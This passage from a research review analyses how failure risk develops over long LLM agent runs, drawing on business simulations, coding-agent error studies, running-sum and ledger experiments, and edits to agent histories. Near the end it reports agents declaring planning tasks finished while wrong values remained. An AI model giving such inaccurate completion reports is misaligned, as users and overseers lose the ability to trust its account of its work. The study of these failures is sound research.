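Other studies find poor management without a clear breakdown. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had each agent run 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse for 180 days. Four of the five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, ended up with less than a simple rule-based stock-management program. The harness carried the conversation from day to day, summarised it when it grew too long and kept a notebook that the summaries did not erase. Shi and colleagues trace the losses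 to infeasible actions, excess stock and a failure to turn feedback into better policies, all of which can hurt an agent from the first week.

Agents also go idle when running real businesses. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven recent models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make money. None earned anything. Almost all chose to sleep for most of the time, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours straight. A measure such as "days until sales stop" would be useless here because there were no sales. An agent that sleeps may be waiting for replies, so whether it has failed depends on what else it could usefully have done.

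*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on lost information. Each of twelve models ran a start-up for a simulated year, three times. The harness dropped old context, and agents could keep information from it only by writing to a scratchpad. Scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. This fits the view that forgetting harms agents, but it might only mean that more capable models take more notes. The paper also attributes 47% of the bankruptcies to a failure to spot dishonest clients. If each new client carries the same risk, the hazard from this source depends on how many clients the agent takes on and doesn't have to rise with the run's age.

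### Bankruptcy dates and the shape of the hazard

Several of these simulations define failure as bankruptcy, which is easy to date but can come months after the agent stops functioning. A Vending-Bench agent that did nothing could pay the $2 daily fee from its starting $500 for 250 days and would go bankrupt around day 260. A chart of bankruptcies among such agents would show no risk for more than eight months and then almost certain failure, even though the agents had failed on the first day. When Backlund and Petersson raised the fee to $5 for GPT-4o mini, every run ended before day 100, when the fees alone would have used up the $500.

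Any starting capital keeps the hazard of bankruptcy near zero at first and lets it rise later, even if the agent's decisions don't get worse. The two GPT-5.6 Sol bankruptcies around day 190 could therefore stem from much earlier errors that took months to use up the money.

Selecting the best runs exaggerates the rise further. *RetailBench* (2026), which simulates a supermarket, reports how long agents survived, but only for each model's longest run. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lasted the full 180 days, Kimi-K2.6 lasted 130, and the rest lasted between 58 and 73. The absence of failures before day 58 may come from this selection rather than from a safe early period followed by wear-out. For example, if runs fail at a constant 2% per day and a researcher keeps the longest of every three, the hazard among the kept runs appears to be about 0.2% on day 10, 1.2% on day 50 and 1.7% on day 100.

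Events on fixed dates create another false pattern. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) uses a simulation called EnterpriseArena, in which the agent manages a small lender's finances for up to 132 months and fails if its cash balance turns negative. The paper reports the share of runs that reach months 32, 59 and 112 and the share that finish, so an analyst can calculate the risk of failure in each interval. But the simulation has three economic crises in a set order, so a cluster of failures during the last one could mean that the agent had deteriorated or that the crisis was severe. An analyst could distinguish these explanations if the crises came at random times in different runs.

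*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has the most suitable design for a study of failure times. Eighteen models each ran an online shop five times for 365 simulated days, under the same context limit, with a rule for dropping old history and an external memory. All 90 runs ended either in bankruptcy or on the last day of the year. None reached the cap of 4,000 turns, so censoring did not depend on how many turns a model used. Bankruptcy means ten consecutive days with a negative bank balance, so the recorded date is later than the mistake that caused it. Every run used the same simulated world, which keeps the difficulty equal but means any seasonal pressure is confounded with run age.

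The main score in *E-Commerce Bench* is again an average, the money at the end of the year relative to the starting stake. Shi and colleagues list *E-Commerce Bench* and *RetailBench* as publicly released and the original Vending-Bench as not, so outsiders could at least run the first two themselves and log the context at each step. For existing runs of current models, *CEO-Bench* is the best source because an online viewer shows the agents' trajectories from all its experiments. An analyst could compare GPT-5.6 Sol's two failed runs with its successful one and look for the first decision where they diverged, which may have come long before day 190.

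## When errors begin in unaltered runs

Wang and colleagues studied where errors began in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, 88 of them from a public collection called Who&When. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the whole log and recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, along with the step at which the symptom appeared.

In the Who&When runs, the fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run. Many runs were short, so the median gap was only 5.5 steps, though the longest was 126. The gap is partly due to defining the symptom as the step where the agents gave their wrong final answer or the run ended. Under this definition, a team that answers only once can't show a symptom until the end, however early it went wrong.

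The step at which each fault began is also uncertain. Human annotators had already marked a decisive mistake in each Who&When run, the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Wang and colleagues have no figure for how often people following their protocol would agree with Claude.

A run may end for reasons that have little to do with the agents. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by one team, a content filter at the model provider cut off the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Dating these failures by the final answer would measure when the filter triggered.

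### How late symptoms imitate wear-out

Dating failures by their symptoms can make early faults look like wear-out, just as dating them by bankruptcy can. Suppose 1,000 runs each have a 5% chance of a fault at each of the first ten steps, and none after that. Every fault then stays hidden for between 10 and 49 steps, with each delay equally likely. Over the first 50 steps, an analyst would find:

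| Steps | New faults | Fault hazard per step | New symptoms | Symptom hazard per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 401 | 5% | 0 | 0% |
| 11–20 | 0 | 0% | 59 | 0.6% |
| 21–30 | 0 | 0% | 100 | 1.1% |
| 31–40 | 0 | 0% | 100 | 1.3% |
| 41–50 | 0 | 0% | 100 | 1.4% |

The symptom hazard rises throughout, although every fault occurred in the first ten steps. More runs would only make the false rise look more certain.

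A median fault position of 0.18 doesn't show a falling hazard either, because a sample of failed runs leaves out the successful ones, which were also at risk. Suppose the failed runs have 40 faults in steps 1–10 and 10 in steps 41–50. If 1,000 runs started and 100 were still running without a fault at step 41, the hazard rose from about 0.4% to 1% per step. If 900 were still running without a fault, the same faults would mean the hazard fell to about 0.1%.

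Expressing the fault's position as a fraction of the run's length adds another distortion, because a fault can make the run longer. If an agent goes wrong at step 10 and gives up at step 20, the fault is at 0.5. If it instead attempts useless repairs until step 50, the same fault is at 0.2.

### Decisive errors in coding agents

Wang and colleagues cite a larger study in which errors also came early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs, 1,184 of which failed, on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench. The agents combined three harnesses with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people independently reviewed each failed run.

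The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The annotators placed the decisive error, the one that determined the failure, at a median of step 7. The median point after which the agent never got back on course was around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16.

At step 2 of one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a code repository. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder and discovered the mistake only at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository.

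Wang and colleagues describe this study as identifying when the first error occurred, but the decisive error may come later because agents often repair earlier mistakes. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent overcame at least one error.

A long history is unlikely to cause errors that occur by step 7. The most common cause was a false assumption about the task or environment (30.7%), followed by missing knowledge (24.0%), and both can affect an agent that has just started. Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement, which seems more likely in a long context, accounted for 14.9%. Zhao and colleagues don't break the causes down by step, so it isn't clear whether forgetting became more common later in runs.

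Because they also kept the successful runs, their totals allow a rough estimate of the hazard. The 1,794 runs contain just over 63,000 steps. Failed runs averaged 42 steps, which leaves about 22 for each successful run. If successful runs were at risk until they finished, and the early errors were spread evenly over the first seven steps, then:

- about 590 decisive errors occurred in 10,800 steps at risk up to step 7, a hazard of 5.5% per step
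- about 590 occurred in 16,600 steps at risk after step 7, a hazard of 3.6% per step

Frailty could explain this fall, since the tasks varied in difficulty and the agents' pass rates ranged from 19% to 45%. Still, the runs show no sign of wear-out, even though successful runs drop out as they finish, which should raise the later hazard. The later half of the decisive errors came at about step 20 on average, so these runs provide little evidence about what happens at step 300.

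Zhao and colleagues also excluded the 1,197 of 5,040 planned runs that ended abnormally or never finished, so some long runs are missing. They acknowledge that dropping runs that timed out may introduce bias. If those runs often went wrong late, the true hazard after step 7 would be higher than this estimate.

Failed runs differed most from successful ones in what the agent did after an error. Visible error signals were about equally common in both groups (72% and 74%), but agents in successful runs responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of cases, compared with 37% in failed runs. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of their 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the agents' mistaken belief before the symptom appeared, but the agents acted on it in only seven. If agents became less likely to recover as a run went on, the failure hazard could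 rise even with a constant rate of new errors, but Zhao and colleagues don't report recovery by run age.

### Waiting for the second marshmallow

A better way to measure hazard is to follow every run from the start and record when it fails. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung did this with a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on self-control. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow, which ended the run, or wait. Agents that waited to the end received two.

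The 84,540 runs covered eight models, most of them small and all now old, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B. Agents either worked alone or saw what others chose. Some had to question themselves before deciding, and many received a persona, such as a child who craves marshmallows.

About 17.6% of runs ended with an early claim, including 6.2% at the first step. The remaining claims imply an average hazard of only 0.7% per later step. The Kaplan-Meier curve, which estimates the share of runs still going at each step, therefore drops sharply at first and then flattens.

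Bogdanov and colleagues distinguish three hazard shapes, judging from plots:

| Shape | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nearly flat | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku |
| Early spike | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-3.1 |
| Early spike and a late rise | Llama-3.1-8B, Devstral-Small-2505 |

The groups are not clear-cut. Qwen3-235B is listed as nearly flat in one table but as an early-spike model in an appendix. GPT-4o-mini made only 15 of the 13,780 classified claims, far too few to establish the shape of its hazard. The late rise, in steps 14–19, is based on more data, with 2,123 classified claims from Llama and 1,183 from Devstral over all steps.

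The paper also gives a median claim time of about 17 steps among failed runs, which would mean that most failures came late. This conflicts with its other results. Runs lasted 16.47 steps on average, so if the 82.4% that waited to the end count as 19 steps each, the others must have claimed after about five steps on average, which is too low for their median to be 17. The reported median probably includes runs that never claimed.

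### Do the personas create the early spike?

Pooling personas could create an early spike even if no agent's hazard fell, because the personas most prone to claiming would tend to do so first (frailty). Compared with adult personas, the odds of claiming at a given step were 8.65 times as high for child personas and 5.6 times as high for seniors.

Persona differences of this size are too small to explain the spike. If each combination of age and craving had a constant hazard, with the published odds ratios and an average of 6.2% at the first step, about 54% of runs would have claimed by step 20, three times the actual share. Differences between models could account for more of the spike, since Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite made a third of the classified claims. But early spikes also appear when Bogdanov and colleagues plot Gemini and Qwen separately by persona, so pooling models and personas probably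 doesn't fully explain the spike.

When the researchers removed the personas, the spike largely disappeared and nearly all agents waited until the end. This shows that personas cause early claims, but not how much of the spike came from pooling, because removing the personas also removes the differences between them. A separate hazard curve for each persona within each model would be more informative.

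### Impatience and competence

Claiming a marshmallow is only loosely comparable to losing competence. The rules explicitly allow it, and an agent told to be a child who craves marshmallows may be playing its part well. Waiting requires no skill, and 20 short exchanges add little to the context. Confusion about the rules is probably the closest thing in this experiment to a breakdown, and it appeared in the reasoning for only 1.6% of the classified claims.

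The late rise for Llama and Devstral is more interesting, because an agent that claims at step 17 gives up the second marshmallow to avoid only a few more steps of waiting. Across all models, agents gave craving or impulse as the reason for 42.6% of early claims and 16.0% of late ones, while they gave fatigue as the reason for 19.7% of late claims. Bogdanov and colleagues think the agents are most likely reproducing the way people talk about waiting.

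The prompt also told agents how many minutes had passed, so they may have been responding to that number rather than to their accumulated history. To test this, researchers could tell a fresh agent that 16 of the 20 minutes have passed. If it claimed as often as an agent that had waited through all 16, the late rise would not depend on the history.

### An error rate that grows with depth

Other researchers infer how errors build up from accuracy on problems of different lengths. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that a model's chance of error at step d is

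ε(d) = ε₀ + (γ/L)·d

where ε₀ is the error rate at the outset and γ/L is the amount added at each step. The chance of completing m steps without error is then at most

exp{−ε₀m − (γ/L)·m(m + 1)/2}

The m² term makes accuracy fall faster than it would with a constant error rate. For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues use 0.02 for ε₀ and 0.001 for γ/L, so the error rate rises from about 2% at the first step to 5% at step 30.

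The main test was a puzzle in which the model had to put a row of items in order by swapping neighbours. The table compares GPT-4o's accuracy with the formula and with a constant error rate that gives the same 50% accuracy at 22 moves:

| Fewest moves needed | GPT-4o | Rising error | Constant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 77% | 73% |
| 30 | 34% | 34% | 39% |
| 50 | below 10% beyond this depth | 10% | 21% |

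A likelihood-ratio test on 5,000 puzzles rejects the constant rate for GPT-4o (p < 0.01). The rising rate fits the accuracies closely, but Guo and colleagues chose its parameters to match them, so the close fit is weaker evidence.

The larger problem is that the depths come from different puzzles, as the lengths did in METR's data. The model has to find the solution as well as keep track of the items, and finding a 30-move solution is harder than carrying out the first 30 moves of a longer one. The model may also write more moves than necessary. If a 10-move puzzle took 10 written moves but a 30-move puzzle took 45, a constant error rate per written move would produce the same kind of accelerating decline. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the error rate after a correct history, which the formula requires.

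Their proposed mechanism also has limited support. They argue that the model's attention, the process by which it draws on earlier text, spreads out as the text grows. They measured this spread in open models, but they estimate that it explains only about 11% of the growth in errors that the formula requires. They attribute the rest to a weakening focus on the relevant text, which they did not measure separately.

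An agent with tools may be able to avoid this sort of error. On puzzles that needed more than 20 moves, the twelve models solved 17–42% by reasoning alone and 76–94% with access to a solver program.

Newer models can also follow much longer sequences. Guo and colleagues estimated that accuracy falls to 50% at a depth of 19 to 31 steps. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one of three recent models followed 320 state changes in a simple rule-based machine with 97% accuracy. This shows that 31 steps is not a general limit, but it does not refute a rising error rate, because the tasks differ.

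### Accuracy on repetitive tasks

Repetitive tasks remove some of these problems, because every step is much the same. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models replace each letter of a string with the next one in the alphabet, add long numbers, and multiply strings of symbols used in quantum physics. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, had no tools. An answer counted as correct only if every letter, digit or symbol was right.

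Accuracy stayed high on short problems, then fell faster than a constant error rate would predict, for all 19 combinations of model and task. The length at which accuracy fell to 50% varied widely. With a 13-letter alphabet, that length was about 16 letters for Claude Sonnet 4 and 167 for GPT-5.

A Weibull curve fitted best on 14 of the 19 combinations. Hou and colleagues do not report its shape parameters, but they give the distance between the 80% and 20% points as a multiple of the length at 50%. This ratio would be 2.0 with a constant error rate, and they found values from 0.61 to 1.55. If the curves are Weibull, those values correspond to a cross-task shape κ between about 1.3 and 3.1, above the 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton found for leading models on METR's tasks. The contrast makes sense if frailty, meaning differences in difficulty between tasks, flattened METR's curves, because two random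 strings of 50 letters are about equally hard to shift.

Hou and colleagues conclude that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. Their data don't establish this, because longer problems differ from the first step onward. Each prompt contained ten problems of the same length, so when the problems were longer, the model had more text to handle even as it wrote its first letter. Suppose the error rate per letter is a constant 0.5% in a 20-letter string and a constant 2% in a 60-letter string. Accuracy would fall from 90% to 30%, well below the 74% that a 0.5% rate would give for 60 letters, even though the hazard doesn't rise during either string.

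Splitting the problems helped, at least for the stronger model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied each pair of physics strings in separate pieces, the length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. With a constant error rate, splitting would make no difference. But the gain could come from shorter problems having fewer errors at every position, or from errors becoming more likely towards the end of a long one. The position of the first wrong symbol would help distinguish these explanations, as the step of the first error did in Serval's ledger experiment. Hou and colleagues have released their raw records, so others could check.

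More recent models still copy longer texts less accurately. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found this in every model tested, and accuracy fell further when the text contained many repeated passages. Longer texts may simply contain more points where a model can lose its place, which would make the task harder from the start even if the risk of error did not rise during the run.

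### Agents in everyday use

Logs from agents in everyday use would avoid the artificial tasks, but they have other problems. *How coding agents fail their users* (Tang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhao and colleagues cite, analyzes 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. Estimating a hazard from such sessions would require the step at which each first error occurred and the length of the sessions without errors.

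Human interventions are easier to count than errors, but the two don't always coincide. A developer may interrupt a sound run because the request has changed, or fail to notice a broken one. Also, if developers start a new session whenever the agent seems to be struggling, the long sessions that remain will be the ones that went well, and the hazard late in a session will look too low.

Reading thousands of sessions by hand is impractical, and automatic monitoring is not yet a good substitute. Zhao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge, from the run so far, whether a coding agent had passed the point of no return. Its positive judgments were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the runs that had passed that point.

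## Experiments that change what is in the context

Researchers can't tell from records of unaltered runs whether an agent's early mistakes cause its later ones. An agent on a hard task will probably make more mistakes both early and late, so the two would be correlated even if the early ones did no harm. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the history in the agent's context themselves, so that the number of mistakes in it no longer depends on how hard the task is.

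### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total.

The paper uses two scores. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no errors so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is right, whether or not the previous total was. Suppose the total should be −18 but the model answers −16. If the next word is worth 25, the true total is 7, but an answer of 9 still counts as a correct update. Because an early error carried forward does not lower turn accuracy, a fall in that score means the model is making new errors more often.

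In the main tests, Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all from 2025, answered without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Qwen3-32B, the best of them, still made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant 1% error rate per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain an error. Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on.

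The models did the lookup and the addition almost perfectly over long runs when each was the only job. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the number directly and only had to keep the total, and faster when they also had to look up the number.

As with Mittal's accuracy figures, a fall in turn accuracy doesn't show that the hazard of a first error rises. Suppose a model errs on 2% of turns before its first error and on 10% after it. By turn 100, about 14% of runs are still error-free, so turn accuracy has fallen from 98% to about 91%, even though the hazard of a first error has stayed at 2%.

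### Rewriting the model's answers

To separate the effect of the history's length from that of its contents, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If the history has no errors, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from the history's length or the number of turns. If accuracy at turn 100 also depends on the share of errors, the contents matter too, because the histories being compared are the same length.

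With an error-free history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, though larger models declined less. Three much larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect. But for all the models, including these three, accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose.

The error-free history also avoids the problem of frailty, because every run reaches turn 100 with no errors in its history, not just those less prone to failure. The lower accuracy is therefore fairly direct evidence of wear-out in the smaller models. The three largest models showed almost no wear-out over 100 turns.

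Self-conditioning can't explain a run's first error, since there are no earlier errors to copy, but it matters when a run can survive a mistake or two. In the same invented model, the error rate is 2% before the first error and 10% after it. If a run fails at its second error, the hazard of failure at step 50 is about 2%, compared with 1% if the error rate had stayed at 2%. The hazard rises in both cases, as in the clean-and-contaminated model from Wang and colleagues, but self-conditioning makes it rise faster.

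Under this scoring, a model that noticed a false total and restored the true one would appear to have made a wrong update. This probably didn't happen often. When Sinha and colleagues gave models several words per turn, even the largest couldn't reliably add more than six without writing out their reasoning, so they are unlikely to have silently rebuilt a total from 100 turns.

### Keeping only the latest turns

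Sinha and colleagues tested whether removing old errors helps by giving Gemma3 12B a sliding window that kept only the most recent turns. The model stayed accurate for longer when the window was shorter.

Shortening the window doesn't separate the effect of context length from the effect of earlier errors, because it removes both text and errors. On average, it doesn't change the share of turns that contain errors, but it makes a history with no errors much more likely. If 5% of turns contain an error at random, a window of 10 turns has a 60% chance of containing none, while a window of 100 turns has a 0.6% chance. With a short window, a model that gets a few turns right in a row can therefore push its earlier mistakes out of the context.

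The running sum also suits a sliding window unusually well, because the model needs only the dictionary and the latest total, not the older turns. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed window suits only tasks without long-range dependencies. In Serval's ledger, for instance, a short window would make it impossible to recognise a code from 300 steps earlier.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

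The Qwen3 models can also reason at length before they answer, which developers call thinking. With thinking on, their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same no matter what share of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Thinking models have had more training that rewards right answers, which may weaken the habit of continuing whatever pattern is in the context. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked on each turn afresh. Its reasoning did not refer back to its earlier answers. (A model that re-added every number after a false total would give the right answer but, on a strict reading of turn accuracy, the wrong update. The paper doesn't say how it scored such cases.)

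Other kinds of reasoning were less effective. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step still self-conditioned when their history contained artificial reasoning with errors. Telling models to check the previous total before continuing improved Gemma3's accuracy early on, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 with thinking gained almost nothing from the same instruction and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

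On harder problems, thinking doesn't fully protect a model either. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave eleven reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to verify each one, and asked for a new solution. These are the results for six of the models on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics contest (HMMT), with 16 attempts per problem:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
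|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 85% | 86% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 49% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 21% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 37% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 34% | 33% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro also scored only slightly lower, although several of their published scores are identical to the last digit, which may be a copying error. On some tasks, a second wrong draft lowered scores much further. In the Game of 24, a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 78% to 43% with one wrong draft and to 25% with two.

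The Qwen3 results seem to contradict the running-sum results, but the tests differ. In the running sum, the history contained only totals, and each turn posed a new, easy question. Cheng and colleagues showed the model full attempts at the same problem it had to solve. In the Game of 24, new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without a draft were, so models seem to reuse parts of a draft they have rejected. Performance still dropped on most tasks when the prompt explicitly labeled the draft as wrong.

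These drafts came from three strong open models, so the model under test was often reading other models' mistakes. Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers over several rounds, seeing only its latest answer each time. Accuracy fell from round to round even though the history didn't accumulate. Here the decline came from what the context contained. A constant chance of making a right answer wrong, combined with a smaller chance of correcting a wrong one, would produce a similar decline, so the model may not have become more error-prone with each round.

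Models seem less able to recover from a mistake when it is repeated in the context. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers as if the model had already given them, then asked the question again. With these errors in context, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed 38% worse on spatial problems and 40% worse on coding. In three small open models, including the same mistake five times instead of once reduced performance by at least another 14%. The added turns also made the context longer, and an agent on a long run will usually make different mistakes rather than repeat one five times.

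Training can reduce self-conditioning. Nam and colleagues inserted artificial errors into the conversations used for reinforcement learning, and models trained this way did 43–60% better in bad contexts than models given the same kind of training without the errors. Estimates of self-conditioning from 2025 models may therefore be too high for newer models if developers have adopted similar training.

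### Removing the reasoning can also do harm

The harness's deletion of old reasoning may be part of why thinking models resist old errors, but Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, found a case where deleting it was disastrous. They had GPT-OSS-120B compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 32-character code, through a chain of 196 tool calls. The model had to carry four large numbers from call to call, and one wrong digit would make the result wrong.

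With its earlier reasoning in the context, the model got the code right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code on the main provider's servers. Without the reasoning, success fell sharply. Moving the same text from the model's reasoning channel to its visible messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026), a related study that covers more models, found that the effect of deleting reasoning from tool-calling sessions depends on the model.

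The success rate looks better than it is because it excludes another 71 runs on the same provider that never produced a code, some of which were aborted development runs. Nearly half of the 71 stopped within the first 24 calls, which points to a high early hazard rather than wear-out. About 120 calls in, seven of the longer runs jumped from round 39 of the procedure to round 48, which none of the correct runs did. A hazard curve would show a spike there, but its fixed position suggests that it is related to the structure of MD5 rather than to accumulated wear.

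### A ledger with several jobs

A single hazard curve can also hide differences between an agent's tasks. Serval scored several tasks separately in the 400-step ledger, where the hazard of missing duplicates or flagging false ones rose about sixfold after step 200. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B had to flag repeated codes, write how many records it had processed, copy each new code in capitals and add two numbers. Its answers, including wrong ones, stayed in the history.

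Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse as the run went on. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps over 20 runs. Errors in copying the code or adding the numbers stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step in every part of the run, although a late increase of up to about twofold is still possible.

Counting all errors and not just the first in each run, there were 8 duplicate-recognition errors before step 200 and 71 after it. The later ones consisted of:

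- 39 false alarms, in which the model reported a new code as a duplicate, compared with one before step 200
- 28 misses of codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, gaps that the design allowed only late in the run
- 4 misses of codes last seen 5 or 40 steps earlier, compared with 7 before step 200

The long gaps made some late steps harder, but gap length can't be the whole explanation, since the model missed 25% of repeats at a gap of 150 steps and only 10% at 300. The false alarms look more like wear-out, because the instruction for a new code never changes. However, a new code at step 350 can be confused with far more old codes than one at step 50. Context length, run age and the number of stored codes all increase together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

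Self-conditioning does not seem to explain the rise. Serval recounted the duplicate-recognition errors using only steps with no earlier error of any kind, and the hazard still rose from about 0.1% to 1.3% per step. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the check was post hoc and included only five errors after step 200.

Larger models recognised duplicates better. After step 173, the hazard was 0.013 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.0016 for the 14-billion one and 0.0005 for the 32-billion one. But across all the rules, five of the 32-billion model's 20 runs made their first error within 25 steps, while six never made one. If that odd pattern is real, it looks more like frailty than ageing.

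### Breaking the counter with irrelevant text

The counter was reliable when nothing interfered with it, but it failed in all 20 runs when Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each new record. Errors in copying and adding hardly changed.

The block's contents or layout must have disturbed the counter, because prompt length doesn't explain the result. The block applied only to the current step and didn't stay in the history, so at step 100 it made the prompt just 14% longer. Runs without the block later reached much longer prompts, and their counters never failed.

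Useful text also made the counter fail. A list of all the codes seen so far cut duplicate-recognition errors by about three quarters on one of the two machines, but the counter still failed in every run, and in half of them by about step 18, so most failures came while the history was still short. Serval then tried a list in the same format with codes that never appeared in the ledger, and the counter failed about as early and as often. The results are too imprecise to show that the two lists are equally harmful, but they don't suggest that relevance matters. A memory system that inserts notes before each step could likewise help an agent with one job and disrupt another.

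The counter seems to work by reading the previous value and adding one. In another test, Serval changed one past answer so that its count was 10 too high. All 20 runs continued from the false number and were still 10 too high about 20 steps later. This differs from self-conditioning because the model made no new mistakes. The turn accuracy used for the running sum would have counted every later step as correct.

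A reminder of the true count, repeated before every record, brought all 20 runs back within two steps. Serval also tested reminders against the irrelevant text, in runs of 200 steps:

| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error | Answers with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant text and the true count | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant text and a neutral sentence of equal length | 19 of 20 | 43% |
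| Irrelevant text, with the true count given once after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

A single reminder was unreliable and often had less influence on the model than its own history. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never recovered, one recovered only briefly, four returned to the right count and kept it, and four returned to it but later lost it. The remaining run had too few steps left to judge.

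This is good evidence that restating important facts can protect an agent, at least in a small model on an artificial task. But the reminder came from a program that always had the right count. A real agent would need a reliable outside record, such as a database it can query, because a reminder copied from its own earlier answers would repeat any errors in them. Zero failures in 20 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17%.

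### When the mistake is also in the world

In the running sum, the total exists only in the conversation, so correcting the history corrects everything. An agent with tools may also have sent the wrong email or saved the wrong file, and correcting the history doesn't undo that. Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in such agents by reading annotated failures from three benchmarks. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) resemble self-conditioning. These figures are weak evidence of self-conditioning, because an agent that repeats a mistake may lack the knowledge to do better.

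Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, ran a controlled test with newer models on 319 tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue for one day of a week. They froze each task two-thirds of the way through, edited the history and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They then scored the share of the next few entries that were correct at the end, and these entries usually included the wrong one.

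With the history unedited, the models got 50% of these entries right. When the history falsely showed that the agent had entered the correct value, they got 44%, even though they could now see that value. This was probably because they had less reason to fix an entry that the history presented as correct. A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

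This doesn't contradict the running-sum result, because the error-free history in that experiment was also accurate. Pakhomov and colleagues made the history look error-free while the mistake remained in the plan. A harness that summarises failed attempts as successes could do the same by accident. Recording both the mistake and its correction might help.

A second experiment used AppWorld, the simulated phone and office apps. Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether a change to the data had really happened and, separately, whether the tool's message reported success or failure:

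| State of the data | Message reports failure | Message reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Change did not happen | 45% | 28% |
| Change happened | 38% | 49% |

The percentages are the share of whole tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed. In both rows, the true message led to better results. For six of the eight models, a success message helped clearly more when the change had really happened, using the paper's stricter threshold. The result for GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker models, was unclear.

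The models in both experiments mostly continued runs that other models had begun, so they may have treated the history differently from how they would treat their own. A limit of 24 steps also cut off many attempts on the planning tasks, more often after the falsified history than after the truthful note, so a higher limit might close some of the gap.

False records of this kind also occur without editing. In 1,350 ordinary runs of the planning tasks, agents said they were finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those the plan still contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as entered. The experiment doesn't show whether such mistakes become harder to fix as a run gets older, because it froze every planning task at the same relative point. Freezing the same runs earlier and later, with the same mistake in each, would test that directly.

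## Experiments that change how long the context is

Researchers can also keep the task the same and change only the amount of text around it. If a model answers the same question worse in a longer prompt, then longer prompts hurt performance even when the history contains no mistakes.

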